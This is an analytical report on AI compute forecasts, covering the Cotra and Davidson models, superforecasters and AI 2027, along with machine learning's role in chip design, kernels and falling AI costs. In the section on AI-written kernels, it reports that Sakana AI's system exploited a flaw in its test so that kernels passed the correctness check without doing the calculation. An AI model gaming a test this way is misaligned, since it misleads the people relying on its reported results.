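The spending figure is a rough estimate. An H100 chip has a peak speed of about one petaFLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. At 40% of that speed, Grok 4 would have taken about 350 million chip-hours, which would cost about $950 million at the October 2026 transaction price of $2.74 an hour. xAI used its own chips and probably paid less. Even if it paid half as much, Cotra's forecast was good, because it implied spending would grow about 200-fold from GPT-3 in five years.

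The forecast assumed that computing per dollar would double every 2.5 years, which matches Epoch AI's figure for chip generations since the early 2010s. Epoch AI has measured faster growth since 2023, at 49% a year, but after five years the two rates would give amounts of computing per dollar that differ by less than a factor of two.

The forecast of algorithmic progress was too low by a factor of 65, or 1.8 orders of magnitude, over five years. It assumed growth of 30% a year, which multiplies effective compute by 3.7 in that time, but growth was threefold a year, which multiplies it by 243. When factors are multiplied, their log errors add, so an error in one carries over in full to the result unless another error cancels it.

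### How one image-recognition study led to the error

For algorithmic progress, Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They took six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 and trained each until it did as well as AlexNet had in 2012. The newest, EfficientNet-B0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. Across the six models, the compute required halved about every 16 months, so efficiency rose about 68% a year.

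Cotra then lowered this rate. The passage that Alexander reproduces gives three reasons:

- Large groups of researchers could work directly on a narrow, well-defined test like image recognition. Nobody could do that for transformative AI, because nobody had built one to test.
- Transformative AI might require separate advances in vision, language and movement, and the slowest could hold back the rest.
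- An earlier study of six areas of computing by Katja Grace seemed to show slightly slower progress, with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

Cotra's adjustment went in the wrong direction, though each reason for it was plausible and Cotra said that this part of the model had received the least work. At 68% a year, algorithms would have multiplied effective compute by 13 in five years, which is too low by a factor of 18. The adjustment lowered the forecast by a further factor of 3.6. Most of the error therefore came from treating the study as typical, and the rest from Cotra's own judgement.

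Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet had become an easy task. Researchers had already found the large efficiency gains on it, while frontier methods still had a lot of room to improve. Later research found that measured progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks.

The figure of 200% is based on data from language models. In 2024 Epoch AI collected results from more than 200 of them, published between 2012 and 2023, and fitted an equation that relates a model's accuracy in predicting text to its size, its training data and its date. The date term captures improvements that size and data cannot explain. It implies that the compute needed for a given accuracy halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months. That interval corresponds to progress of about 80% to 430% a year. This estimate is much less certain than those for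 spending and hardware, but even its lower end is far above 30%.

### Which total did the forecasters expect?

Published comparisons give different figures for how fast Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow. Alexander gives 3.6-fold a year, while another common figure is 2.5-fold. In both comparisons, the observed rate is 11- to 12-fold a year.

Cotra's assumptions support the lower figure for the long run. She assumes that spending doubles every two years after 2025, which is 1.41-fold growth a year. Multiplying by 1.32 for hardware and 1.3 for algorithms gives 2.4. Alexander also uses 3.6 for the observed growth in physical compute, so he may have put that number in the wrong place.

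But 2.4 is the wrong baseline for the years up to 2025, because Cotra expected spending to catch up quickly in that period. Spending would have to grow 2.9-fold a year to go from GPT-3's $4.6 million to $1 billion in five years, which makes the product about 5. Cotra's forecast for those years was therefore too low by a little over a factor of two a year, nearly all of it due to algorithms. Comparing 2.5 with 12 overstates that error by about a factor of two.

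The lower growth rate makes a large difference over longer periods. Alexander describes the model as requiring growth of about twelve orders of magnitude. Starting from 2020, that would take until 2031 if growth were 12-fold a year (11 years), but until 2052 if it were 2.4-fold (32 years).

### Was the method at fault?

Alexander defends the method. In 2020, Cotra correctly assumed that AI would improve mainly through more compute, that effective compute would grow smoothly, and that companies would spend vastly more. Alexander argues that correcting one or two numbers would have made the model a remarkable forecast. He reports that John Crox put Epoch AI's measurements into Davidson's model and got a date of 2030.

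The faster growth rates alone move the date in Davidson's model only from about 2040 to 2034. The rest of the shift, to 2030, comes from a higher estimate of how much AI research existing systems could already automate, which is a judgement about AI's abilities rather than a measurement of its inputs. The 2030 date is still a forecast, and although it matches what many people in the field now expect, they may be wrong too.

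The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model had many parts but depended on a few guesses, and noted that the algorithmic forecast rested on one paper about image recognition. This criticism was accurate, and it was made before the outcome was known. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, objected that the biological estimates had no real connection to how people would build AI, and expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant.

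People disagree about whether such a method has appeared. Since 2024, "reasoning" models have gained ability by doing more computation while answering a question, a factor Cotra's model leaves out. Alexander considers this a minor change in the trend. Others consider it just the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind, since it let developers improve their models without the usual increase in training compute.

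Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, made the most practical criticism, which was that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used a single value for some growth rates instead of a range. The model's probability for dates as early as today's typical forecast was less than 10%. Ranges would have helped only if they were wider than the range of published estimates, because the halving times that Cotra cited ran from 13 to 36 months and the later estimate for language models was eight months.

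### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 people. Some were specialists in fields such as AI, and others were superforecasters, who had proved accurate in earlier tournaments. One question asked how much the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024. The superforecasters' median answer was $35 million, while Cotra had forecast $1 billion for 2025.

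Their forecast was out of date almost immediately. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, while the tournament was still running, but did not announce it until March 2023. GPT-4's compute would cost $40 million even at the 2026 rental price of a newer, more efficient chip. At the same price, the compute for Gemini Ultra, which had the largest known training run at the end of 2024, would cost about $95 million, nearly three times the forecast.

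A factor of three is a modest error by the standards of this field, but the superforecasters' error would have been much larger if the deadline had been two months later. In February 2025 xAI released Grok 3, whose compute would cost about $670 million at the same price, 19 times the superforecasters' forecast. Records of this kind rise in jumps, so a forecast's measured error can depend on whether the deadline falls before or after a jump.

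The superforecasters expected spending to grow too slowly. Their forecast implies growth of about 55% a year from GPT-3's $4.6 million, whereas Epoch AI finds that training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year. Such caution serves forecasters well on most questions, because most things change little in two years, but it works badly for a quantity that has been multiplying each year.

Much like Tetlock's political experts, individual forecasters in the tournament did not beat simple rules such as "no change" or "the trend continues" on the questions with known answers. For training compute, however, no rule can determine which trend to use.

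### "Situational Awareness" and "AI 2027"

Two widely read forecasts of AI's near future also contain compute figures specific enough to check. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published the essay series *Situational Awareness*. It forecast the size of the largest training cluster at two-year intervals, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents.

| Around 2026 | Forecast | Outcome |
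|---|---|---|
| Size | 1 million H100s | 1.5 million (Colossus 2, in Memphis) |
| Power | 1 gigawatt | Just under 1 gigawatt |
| Cost | Tens of billions of dollars | About $35 billion for a site of similar power |

The size, power and cost in the last column come from Epoch AI. The cost is for a data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana. All three forecasts were good, but they were made only two years ahead. A site of this size takes about two years to build, so some of the plans already existed when Aschenbrenner wrote.

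The forecast of 10 million H100s and 10 gigawatts for around 2028 is harder to meet. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. Unless another company builds a much larger site that year, the forecast number of H100s will be more than double the actual number.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, follows a fictional leading AI company. In late 2025 the company's newest public model has been trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the estimate for Grok 4, though the difference is within the margin of error for such estimates. The company is also finishing data centres that could train a model with 10²⁸ FLOP. No public estimate for a real model has come near 10²⁸ FLOP, and Greenblatt's guess for Mythos Preview is a tenth of that.

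The forecast for the world's total stock of AI computing has been more accurate than the one for the largest training run. It predicted growth of about 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027, and Epoch AI's estimate for the most recent year is 2.6-fold. The total was easier to forecast because it depends on the output of a few chip makers, who plan their factories years in advance. The size of a single run depends on how one company divides its chips between training, research and serving customers, and the company can change that division within weeks.

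## Does machine learning raise computing power?

The world's stock of AI computing grows mainly because companies keep buying chips, and they buy so many because customers want machine learning. This demand has had a huge effect so far. Machine learning could also raise computing power by designing better chips or getting more work out of existing ones, but that effect has so far been small.

### Demand pays for more chips

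The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, according to Epoch AI. Since 2024 it has grown 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

By January 2026 the total sold had passed 15 million H100 equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Those chips would draw more than 10 gigawatts, about twice as much as New York City. The stock had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but only 2.6-fold in the most recent year Epoch AI measured. The slowdown follows from the sales figures, because if sales grow at a steady rate and owners retire few chips, the stock eventually grows at the same rate as sales, now 2.5-fold a year.

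The largest data centres have grown faster than the world's total computing power. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. A forecaster who used the largest data centre to estimate growth in the world's computing power would therefore overestimate it.

More chips are not the same as better chips. A company that buys two H100s instead of one doubles its computing power, but neither chip runs any faster and the company pays twice as much. A simple identity separates the two effects:

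growth in computing sold = growth in spending × growth in computing per dollar

The amount of computing power sold has grown 2.5-fold a year and computing power per dollar 1.49-fold, so spending must have grown about 1.68-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for 56% of the growth and the increase in computing power per dollar for 44%. This split is approximate because the two growth rates cover slightly different years.

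The split matters for long forecasts because spending cannot keep growing this fast indefinitely, while better chips provide more computing power even on a fixed budget. Five more years of 68% growth would take annual spending on AI infrastructure from nearly $1 trillion to about $13 trillion, roughly two-fifths of the present US economy. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep building at the same pace.

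Supply is also a limit. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, said shortages of parts were holding AI back: "Right now, it's memory chips, but it'll probably be something else tomorrow" (Albergotti, 2026, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*). When memory makers switch production from personal computers to AI chips, some of the new AI computing power replaces other computing power, so the world's total rises by less than the AI total does.

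Even so, Vipul Naik was right in 2014 to expect growth to come from companies with large amounts of data to process rather than from consumers. It is less clear whether this demand has improved the chips. Wright's law implies that it should, but the effect of production could not be separated from the effect of time in past data. In 2026, demand also raised memory prices and the cost of renting chips.

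### Google's chip layouts

The best-known attempt to improve chips with machine learning concerns layout, the stage of design when engineers decide where on the silicon to put each block of memory and each small logic circuit. Long wires slow signals and waste power, so engineers try to keep them short without running too many through the same spot.

Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, gave this job to reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from a score:

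1. The program places the memory blocks on a grid, one at a time.
2. A conventional method fills in the logic circuits around them.
3. The program receives a score for the estimated length and crowding of the wires, and adjusts its choices for the next attempt.

The team first trained the program on blocks from earlier Google chips. They then compared its layouts for five blocks of a Google AI chip with those of human engineers and an academic layout program. They reported that the program took under six hours and that its layouts were as good as the engineers' or better on power, speed and area. Google used the method in its next AI chip.

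Outsiders could not repeat this test because the chip designs were secret. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, instead rebuilt the missing parts of Google's published code and ran it on public designs. A commercial program generally did better, and so did simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes and gradually stops accepting bad ones. The team also found that Google's code used starting positions from a commercial design program. Kahng, who had earlier chaired the design group of the chip industry's roadmap, had praised Google's work in a 2021 commentary in *Nature*, which he withdrew in 2023. Some Google researchers had reached similar conclusions in an internal paper, which Google declined to publish, saying it fell short of the company's standards.

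Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that Kahng's group had not tested the same method. They said the group had skipped the practice stage, used a twentieth as many processes to gather experience, stopped before training had finished, and chosen chip designs for older manufacturing technology. Google's team also reported that leaving out the commercial starting positions made no difference. *Nature* investigated the original paper and kept it, with an addendum.

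Both sides could be right about their own tests. A system may lose to simulated annealing on public designs when it has had no practice, but beat Google's engineers on Google's designs after practising. The critics' main complaint is still valid, however, because the 2021 comparison did not include the best commercial software, which most chip designers would use instead.

Google says the system shortened the wires in the blocks it laid out by 3.2% on one generation of its chips and 6.2% on a later one, compared with its engineers' layouts. Wire length is only one of several things that determine a chip's speed. Even a 6.2% gain in the whole chip's speed would equal about ten weeks of ordinary progress, since AI chips get 36% faster each year.

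### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind (2025) reported gains from a more general system called AlphaEvolve. According to Google Cloud, language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. The method therefore suits problems where a computer can measure success.

| Task | Compared with | Reported gain |
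|---|---|---|
| Assigning jobs to machines in data centres | Google's existing rule | 0.7% of Google's computing resources recovered, on average |
| Splitting up large matrix multiplications | Rules written by Google's experts | Routine 23% faster, Gemini training time 1% shorter |
| Arithmetic circuit in a Google AI chip | The engineers' circuit | Unnecessary bits removed |

The scheduling gain comes from reducing what VentureBeat calls "stranded resources". A machine that has run out of memory cannot take another job, even if half its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve found a short rule for matching jobs to machines that leaves fewer machines in this state. Google tested the rule on simulations of past workloads before using it in its data centres.

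These comparisons are more demanding than many in this field, because Google already had experts working on the same problems and a strong reason to save computing. But Google was measuring its own systems. The circuit result is the weakest. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge in the AlphaEvolve technical paper (2025) that Google's ordinary design software found the same unnecessary bits at a later stage, so the finished chip would have been no worse without AlphaEvolve.

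Google DeepMind (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve is now a regular tool for designing Google's AI chips, and that in two days it found better rules for choosing which data to keep in fast memory, a task that previously took people months. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, says that engineers built one of AlphaEvolve's circuits directly into the next generation of chips because the design was so efficient, but he gives no figure for the effect on speed or cost.

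### AI-written programs for graphics chips

A chip reaches its peak speed only if its programs keep it supplied with data. Graphics chips rely on low-level programs called kernels to do this and to divide each calculation among thousands of small processing units. Few people write kernels well, so language models that could write good ones would raise the useful output of chips companies already own.

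Early results were modest. In *KernelBench*, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) gave language models 250 tasks and compared the kernels the models wrote with those in PyTorch, the standard software for machine learning. The best models matched PyTorch's speed in fewer than 20% of the tasks.

Also in February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI said its new system wrote kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch's. Outside programmers checked the published code within a day, and one found that a kernel listed as 150 times as fast was in fact three times slower. Sakana then admitted that its system had found a flaw in how the test handled memory, which let some kernels pass the correctness check without doing the calculation properly. Exploiting the flaw was an easy way for the system to get the high scores it was searching for.

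A simple calculation would have raised doubts about the claim. If a standard program runs at 20% of a chip's peak speed, which is the low end of the usual range for AI training, a program that does the same arithmetic on the same chip can be at most five times as fast. Larger gains are possible only if the standard program is very inefficient or the new one avoids some of the arithmetic.

More careful tests did find gains. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) that the best model it tried, given several attempts and tools for checking its work, made the KernelBench tasks run 1.8 times as fast on average. AlphaEvolve made one widely used kernel for language models 32% faster. The 32% figure may be the more useful guide, because experts had already tuned that kernel by hand, as AI companies do with the kernels they run most.

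### Faster matrix multiplication on paper

Most of the arithmetic in AI is multiplying matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. In autumn 2026, OpenAI released AI-generated proofs about how the minimum number of operations this requires grows with the size of the matrices.

The method taught in schools takes n³ multiplications to multiply two n-by-n matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. When larger matrices are repeatedly divided into smaller blocks, his method needs only about n^2.81 multiplications. For 1,024-by-1,024 matrices, it cuts the number from 1.07 billion to 282 million, according to Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones*.

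The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of n that the number of operations needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices can approach. By 2024, mathematicians had shown that it was at most about 2.371. In October 2026 OpenAI proved that it is at most 9/4, or 2.25. In November the company released a proof that it is exactly 9/4, and formalised that value in Lean, a program that checks proofs. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that the November paper also gives a minimum number of operations for every matrix size, although the Lean version does not cover the exact constant in it. By the paper's formula, multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions, which is about three million when n is 1,024.

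Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, turned the October result into an explicit procedure. Its basic step obtains c + 2 products of polynomials from only c multiplications, at the price of making the polynomials slightly longer. Repeating the step often enough gives any exponent above

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

With c = 10 this is 2.37, about the same as the old record. With c = 100 it is 2.26, and it approaches 2.25 as c grows. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) gave another version of the proof that works for every number system in which division is possible.

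None of this makes an AI chip faster, because the exponent describes only how the work grows as matrices become extremely large. Suppose a method takes C × n^(9/4) operations for matrices with n rows, where C is a fixed number. It beats the school method only if n is greater than C^(4/3). If C were a million, the matrices would need more than 100 million rows, and storing one of them in 16-bit numbers would take 20 petabytes. The matrices in AI models usually have thousands or tens of thousands of rows. Pass calls the new method "galactic" because its constants are enormous.

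Weinstein (2026) observes in *Will fast matrix multiplication ever be practical?* that even Strassen's method, which has a small constant factor, struggles to beat the ordinary method in everyday computing. Strassen's method saves one multiplication in eight but needs many more additions, which means moving more data. AI chips also have special circuits that do the ordinary method's multiplications and additions together very quickly. AlphaEvolve's 23% gain came from a better way of dividing up the work in the ordinary method. So far, arranging data well has improved practical speed more than reducing the number of multiplications.

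### One-off gains and faster growth

A percentage gain means little to a forecaster until it is compared with the growth that would have happened anyway. If a quantity grows by a factor of G each year, a one-off gain of a fraction g brings its future level forward by

ln(1 + g) / ln(G) years

If every owner of AI computing adopted a scheduling rule as good as AlphaEvolve's and gained 0.7% in usable capacity, the world would reach each future level of AI computing about 2.7 days sooner. The stock of AI computing grows 2.6-fold a year, so a 0.7% gain equals ln(1.007) / ln(2.6) = 0.0073 years of growth.

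| One-off gain | Yearly growth without it | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% more usable capacity | AI computing stock, 2.6-fold | 2.7 days |
| 1% less training time | Training compute, 5-fold | 2.3 days |
| Twice as much usable capacity | AI computing stock, 2.6-fold | 8.7 months |

For Google, 0.7% of its computing is worth enough money to easily justify the research, but a change that small makes no visible difference to a ten-year forecast.

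Repeated gains, by contrast, change the growth rate. If engineers found another 0.7% every year, the stock would grow 2.62-fold a year instead of 2.6-fold. To raise growth to threefold a year, they would need a new gain of 15% every year on top of the present trend. Like earlier design software, machine learning raises the trend only to the extent that it yields more improvements than people would have found without it.

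Faster design could be one source of lasting gains. Suppose each new AI chip takes 24 months to develop and is 85% faster than the last, which amounts to growth of 36% a year. If automatic layout cut two months from every project, the same improvement would arrive every 22 months and growth would rise to 40% a year. After ten years, chips would be about a third faster than on the old trend. But this works only if the manufacturing improvements that each generation depends on also arrive two months sooner, and automatic layout doesn't speed up factory construction.

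### Why a large speed-up of one part may hardly matter

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the part of a job that nobody has improved limits the speed of the whole. If a part that takes up a share p of the time becomes s times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

AlphaEvolve's matrix routine illustrates Amdahl's law. The routine became 23% faster, so s = 1.23, and training time fell by 1%. The law implies that the routine had taken up about 5% of training time. Even if AlphaEvolve had made it infinitely fast, training would have become less than 6% faster.

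The law also explains why each further improvement to the same part brings less. Suppose a kernel takes up half of a program's time. Making the kernel twice as fast makes the program 1.33 times as fast. Making it ten times as fast makes the program 1.82 times as fast, and no kernel, however fast, can make the program twice as fast. The overall gain from a reported tenfold speed-up of one part therefore depends on what share of the total time that part used to take.

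### Whether the trend has moved

If machine learning were already raising computing power by improving chip design, growth in computing per dollar should have sped up. Epoch AI's estimate of that growth rate is higher since 2023 than over the long run, but most of the recent gain came with the move to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and nothing in the data links that move to AI-designed circuits or layouts.

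Google DeepMind is one of the companies that use AI most heavily in their own research. In its October 2026 safety report on its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, the company said it had found no significant overall speed-up in AI research. The Russian technology site iXBT gives the details in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). The assessment drew on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists. AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but people still had to work on about 88% of changes. People also chose the research directions, designed the experiments and worked out what had gone wrong in training.

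Amdahl's law makes this less surprising. The share of code changes that staff handed over completely to AI rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. If those changes would otherwise have taken the same share of all research time, and took none with AI, research would have been 8% faster in April and 13.5% faster in September. The true gain could be larger because AI also helps with the other changes, but it could also be smaller because writing code is only part of research.

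Google DeepMind also tracks its models with an index that combines 92 tests. The index rose by 0.091 points a month before April 2026 and 0.118 points a month afterwards. That is 30% faster, but the difference is not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power rather than help from AI.

Google's leaders have made bolder claims about the same period. Sergey Brin, a Google co-founder, said in October that Gemini models were already helping to create their successors. In an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called such self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing abilities, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build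 better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports that he also cited Google's computing infrastructure and its own AI chips as advantages.

The October report and the November interview could both be accurate. Google had released three more Gemini 4 models by the time of the interview, and AI's contribution may have grown. AI can also be a major factor in making a model without making the whole process much faster. But the report deserves more weight for now because it includes measurements, whereas Kavukcuoglu was promoting the company's products and gave no figure for the speed-up.

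Even a large speed-up in AI research would not by itself add computing power, because better training methods count as algorithmic progress. Computing power would rise only if the faster research also led to better chips, or if better models attracted even more spending on chips. The index of 92 tests should help settle whether research has sped up. If it keeps rising by 0.118 points a month for another year, chance will become a much less likely explanation.

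## Does machine learning lower the cost of computing?

Machine learning has done little so far to lower the price of a unit of computing, and in 2026 demand for it raised the price of renting AI chips. The price of reaching a fixed level of AI performance, such as a given score on a science test, has fallen very quickly. Total spending has risen because companies buy far more computing for AI than they used to.

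| Cost | Example | Recent change per year |
|---|---|---|
| A unit of computing | A given speed, bought as new AI chips | Down 33% |
| A fixed AI result | A test question answered at a set level of accuracy | Down 92%, or 13-fold |
| The total bill | Anthropic's spending on computing | Up fourfold |

All three figures come from Epoch AI.

### How to measure price at fixed performance

Companies charge for language models by the token, a chunk of text about as long as a short word. The price of a token does not show what a fixed result costs, because a token from a new model may be worth much more than one from an old model. In March 2025, Epoch AI therefore held the result constant:

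1. Choose a test and a score that was a record when some model first reached it.
2. Go through later models in order of release. Keep each one that reaches the score at a lower price than every earlier model that did so.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of those prices. Its slope gives the yearly rate of decline.

The table applies this to the score that GPT-4 achieved on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology.

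| Date | Cheapest model scoring at least 33% | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

The fitted line falls 40-fold a year, while the first and last prices alone give 27-fold. Nearly all of the fall came in the first 14 months, and the price hardly changed over the next seven months. The required score is also low, since each question has four options and guessing would get about 25% right.

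### The main estimates

Across six tests and many scores, Epoch AI found rates of price decline from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The extremes are closer before conversion to yearly rates. In the slowest trend, the price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on a coding test fell 27-fold in 18 months. In the fastest, the price of matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond fell 62-fold in seven months. That trend is based on only four models, and its 900-fold yearly rate is an extrapolation, since no price actually fell that much in a year.

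In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of running a model on a whole test instead of the price per token. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price available between April 2024 and November 2025. They then estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

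| Test | Yearly fall in cost | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 |

They summarise this as a 5- to 10-fold fall each year. The result for software is almost uninformative because its range includes a rise in cost.

Roodman and Bye (2026) give the newest estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of a longer Epoch AI report. They tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. It fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for game-based puzzles.

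Their main example is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could reach that score for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did so for 0.04 cents, about 725 times less. (Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* gives the threshold as 81.25%, which agrees with the 75% if the latter is adjusted for lucky guesses.) This price fell much faster than the average, since a 13-fold fall each year amounts to only a 47-fold fall in 18 months.

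Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a far slower decline. Zhu combined scores from 64 tests into one capability scale and estimated how the average list price per token changed at a given level. From January 2025 to July 2026, that price fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold. Other reasonable ways of handling the uncertainty in the scale gave falls of 29% to 59%. The main price index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

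### Why the estimates differ

Some of the gap comes from which models each estimate includes. A buyer who always switches to the best-value model benefits from every price cut, but many buyers do not switch, and Zhu's index averages over the whole market. When Gundlach and colleagues included every model, their estimate of the price decline on GPQA Diamond shrank from 5.3-fold to 3.8-fold a year.

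That cannot be the full explanation, because Zhu also tracked the cheapest models above two fixed levels of capability, and their prices per token fell only 1.6- and 2.3-fold a year. One possible reason is that newer models need fewer tokens to reach the same score, which lowers the cost per question but not the price per token. Zhu could not test this because the available token counts came from a single measurement in summer 2026 and covered only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch AI's result.

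The cost of reaching a performance level also falls faster when that level is new. Roodman and Bye found that it falls by 66% a quarter at first, or 75-fold a year, and by 32% a quarter two years later, or 4.7-fold a year. They suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for an ability nobody else offers. Gundlach and colleagues saw a similar pattern, with costs falling 31-fold a year for the highest range of science scores and 1.7-fold a year for the lowest.

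A forecaster should therefore not expect a single ability to keep getting 13 times cheaper each year for long. If the quarterly fall slowed evenly from the first rate to the second over two years and then stayed there, the ability would become about 350 times cheaper in two years and 36,000 times cheaper in five. At a constant 13-fold a year, the five-year figure would be 370,000, about ten times as high.

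### Hardware, better models and thinner margins

Prices for using AI models can fall because chips get cheaper, because models and programs need less computation, or because sellers accept less profit. Gundlach and colleagues used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to separate these causes. Many companies sell access to the same open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. If prices for all models fall faster than prices for open-weight ones, the difference is a rough measure of shrinking margins. Dividing the open-weight price trend by the improvement in hardware gives the gain from better models and programs.

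| Cause | Science test | Mathematics test |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Better models and programs | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Thinner margins | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| All three multiplied | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

The hardware figure seems to contain a small error. Gundlach and colleagues assume that hardware costs fell by 30% a year, but the estimate they cite is a 30% rise in performance per dollar, which is a 23% fall in cost. Correcting this raises the gain from better models and programs to about 3.5-fold.

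The change in margins is much less certain. The 90% interval for open-weight models on the science test runs from 2.2- to 9.6-fold, so the data are compatible with no change. The result also depends on looking only at the best-value models. Across all open-weight models, the cost of the science test fell just 1.2-fold a year, less than cheaper hardware alone would produce.

Sellers may also charge less than their costs. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that investors are covering the AI companies' losses, so subsidies may explain part of the fall in price. But people can run open-weight models on their own computers, where no seller's margin or subsidy affects the cost. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card were at most about a year behind the leading models, so subsidies cannot account for most of the fall.

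### Machine learning or human engineers?

The gain of about threefold a year covers every improvement in models and programs, whoever found it, and people devised many of the best-known ones. FlashAttention, published in 2022, is a better way of moving data within a chip. It made one language model train about three times as fast, according to Eurasia Review's *Moore's Law And The Price Of A Useful Answer*. Developers also learned to train smaller models on more text, as a16z, the website of Andreessen Horowitz, explained in 2024.

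Machine learning systems help lower the cost of computing in at least two ways. In distillation, developers train a small, cheap model on the answers of a large one. The large model does part of the work, but people choose the method and run it. AI systems can also find savings themselves. AlphaEvolve, for example, found a way to make a kernel 32% faster. If that kernel took up half of a model's running time, the whole model would run 14% faster. At a threefold improvement a year, that equals about six weeks of ordinary progress.

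The timing suggests that human engineers still account for most of the gain. Algorithms for training language models were already improving about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023, when people wrote nearly all the code. Roodman and Bye also found rough evidence that prices at fixed performance have fallen at about the same rate since late 2021. If AI systems had taken over much of the work, prices should have started falling faster. But savings may be getting harder to find, and AI's help may have made up for this.

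A developer could get better evidence by giving AI tools to randomly chosen engineering teams and comparing how much computation they saved with how much the other teams saved. Developers could also publish the size of each saving and whether a person or an AI system proposed it. Without such data, forecasters can extend the trend in prices but have little basis for adding a further gain from AI improving AI.

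### Forecasts of the price of AI

The best-known forecast is from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who wrote in February 2025 that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. His evidence was a 150-fold drop in the price per token from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. In Epoch AI's data, the price fell only fivefold between those models but 144-fold from GPT-4 to the smaller GPT-4o mini, so Altman probably meant GPT-4o mini.

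Read as a forecast, the statement implies a 32-fold fall in 18 months.

| Measure | Fall in 18 months | Altman's rate was |
|---|---|---|
| A score of 75% on GPQA Diamond | 725-fold | 23 times too cautious |
| Average of Epoch AI's five tests | 47-fold | 1.5 times too cautious |
| Gundlach and colleagues, science test | 12-fold | 2.6 times too optimistic |
| Zhu's average price per token | 2.1-fold | 15 times too optimistic |

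The second row most closely matches what Altman described, and by that measure his forecast was good. But that average and the estimate in the third row both include data from before he wrote. The other two rows avoid this problem, but one is a single striking example and the other measures the price of tokens rather than of results.

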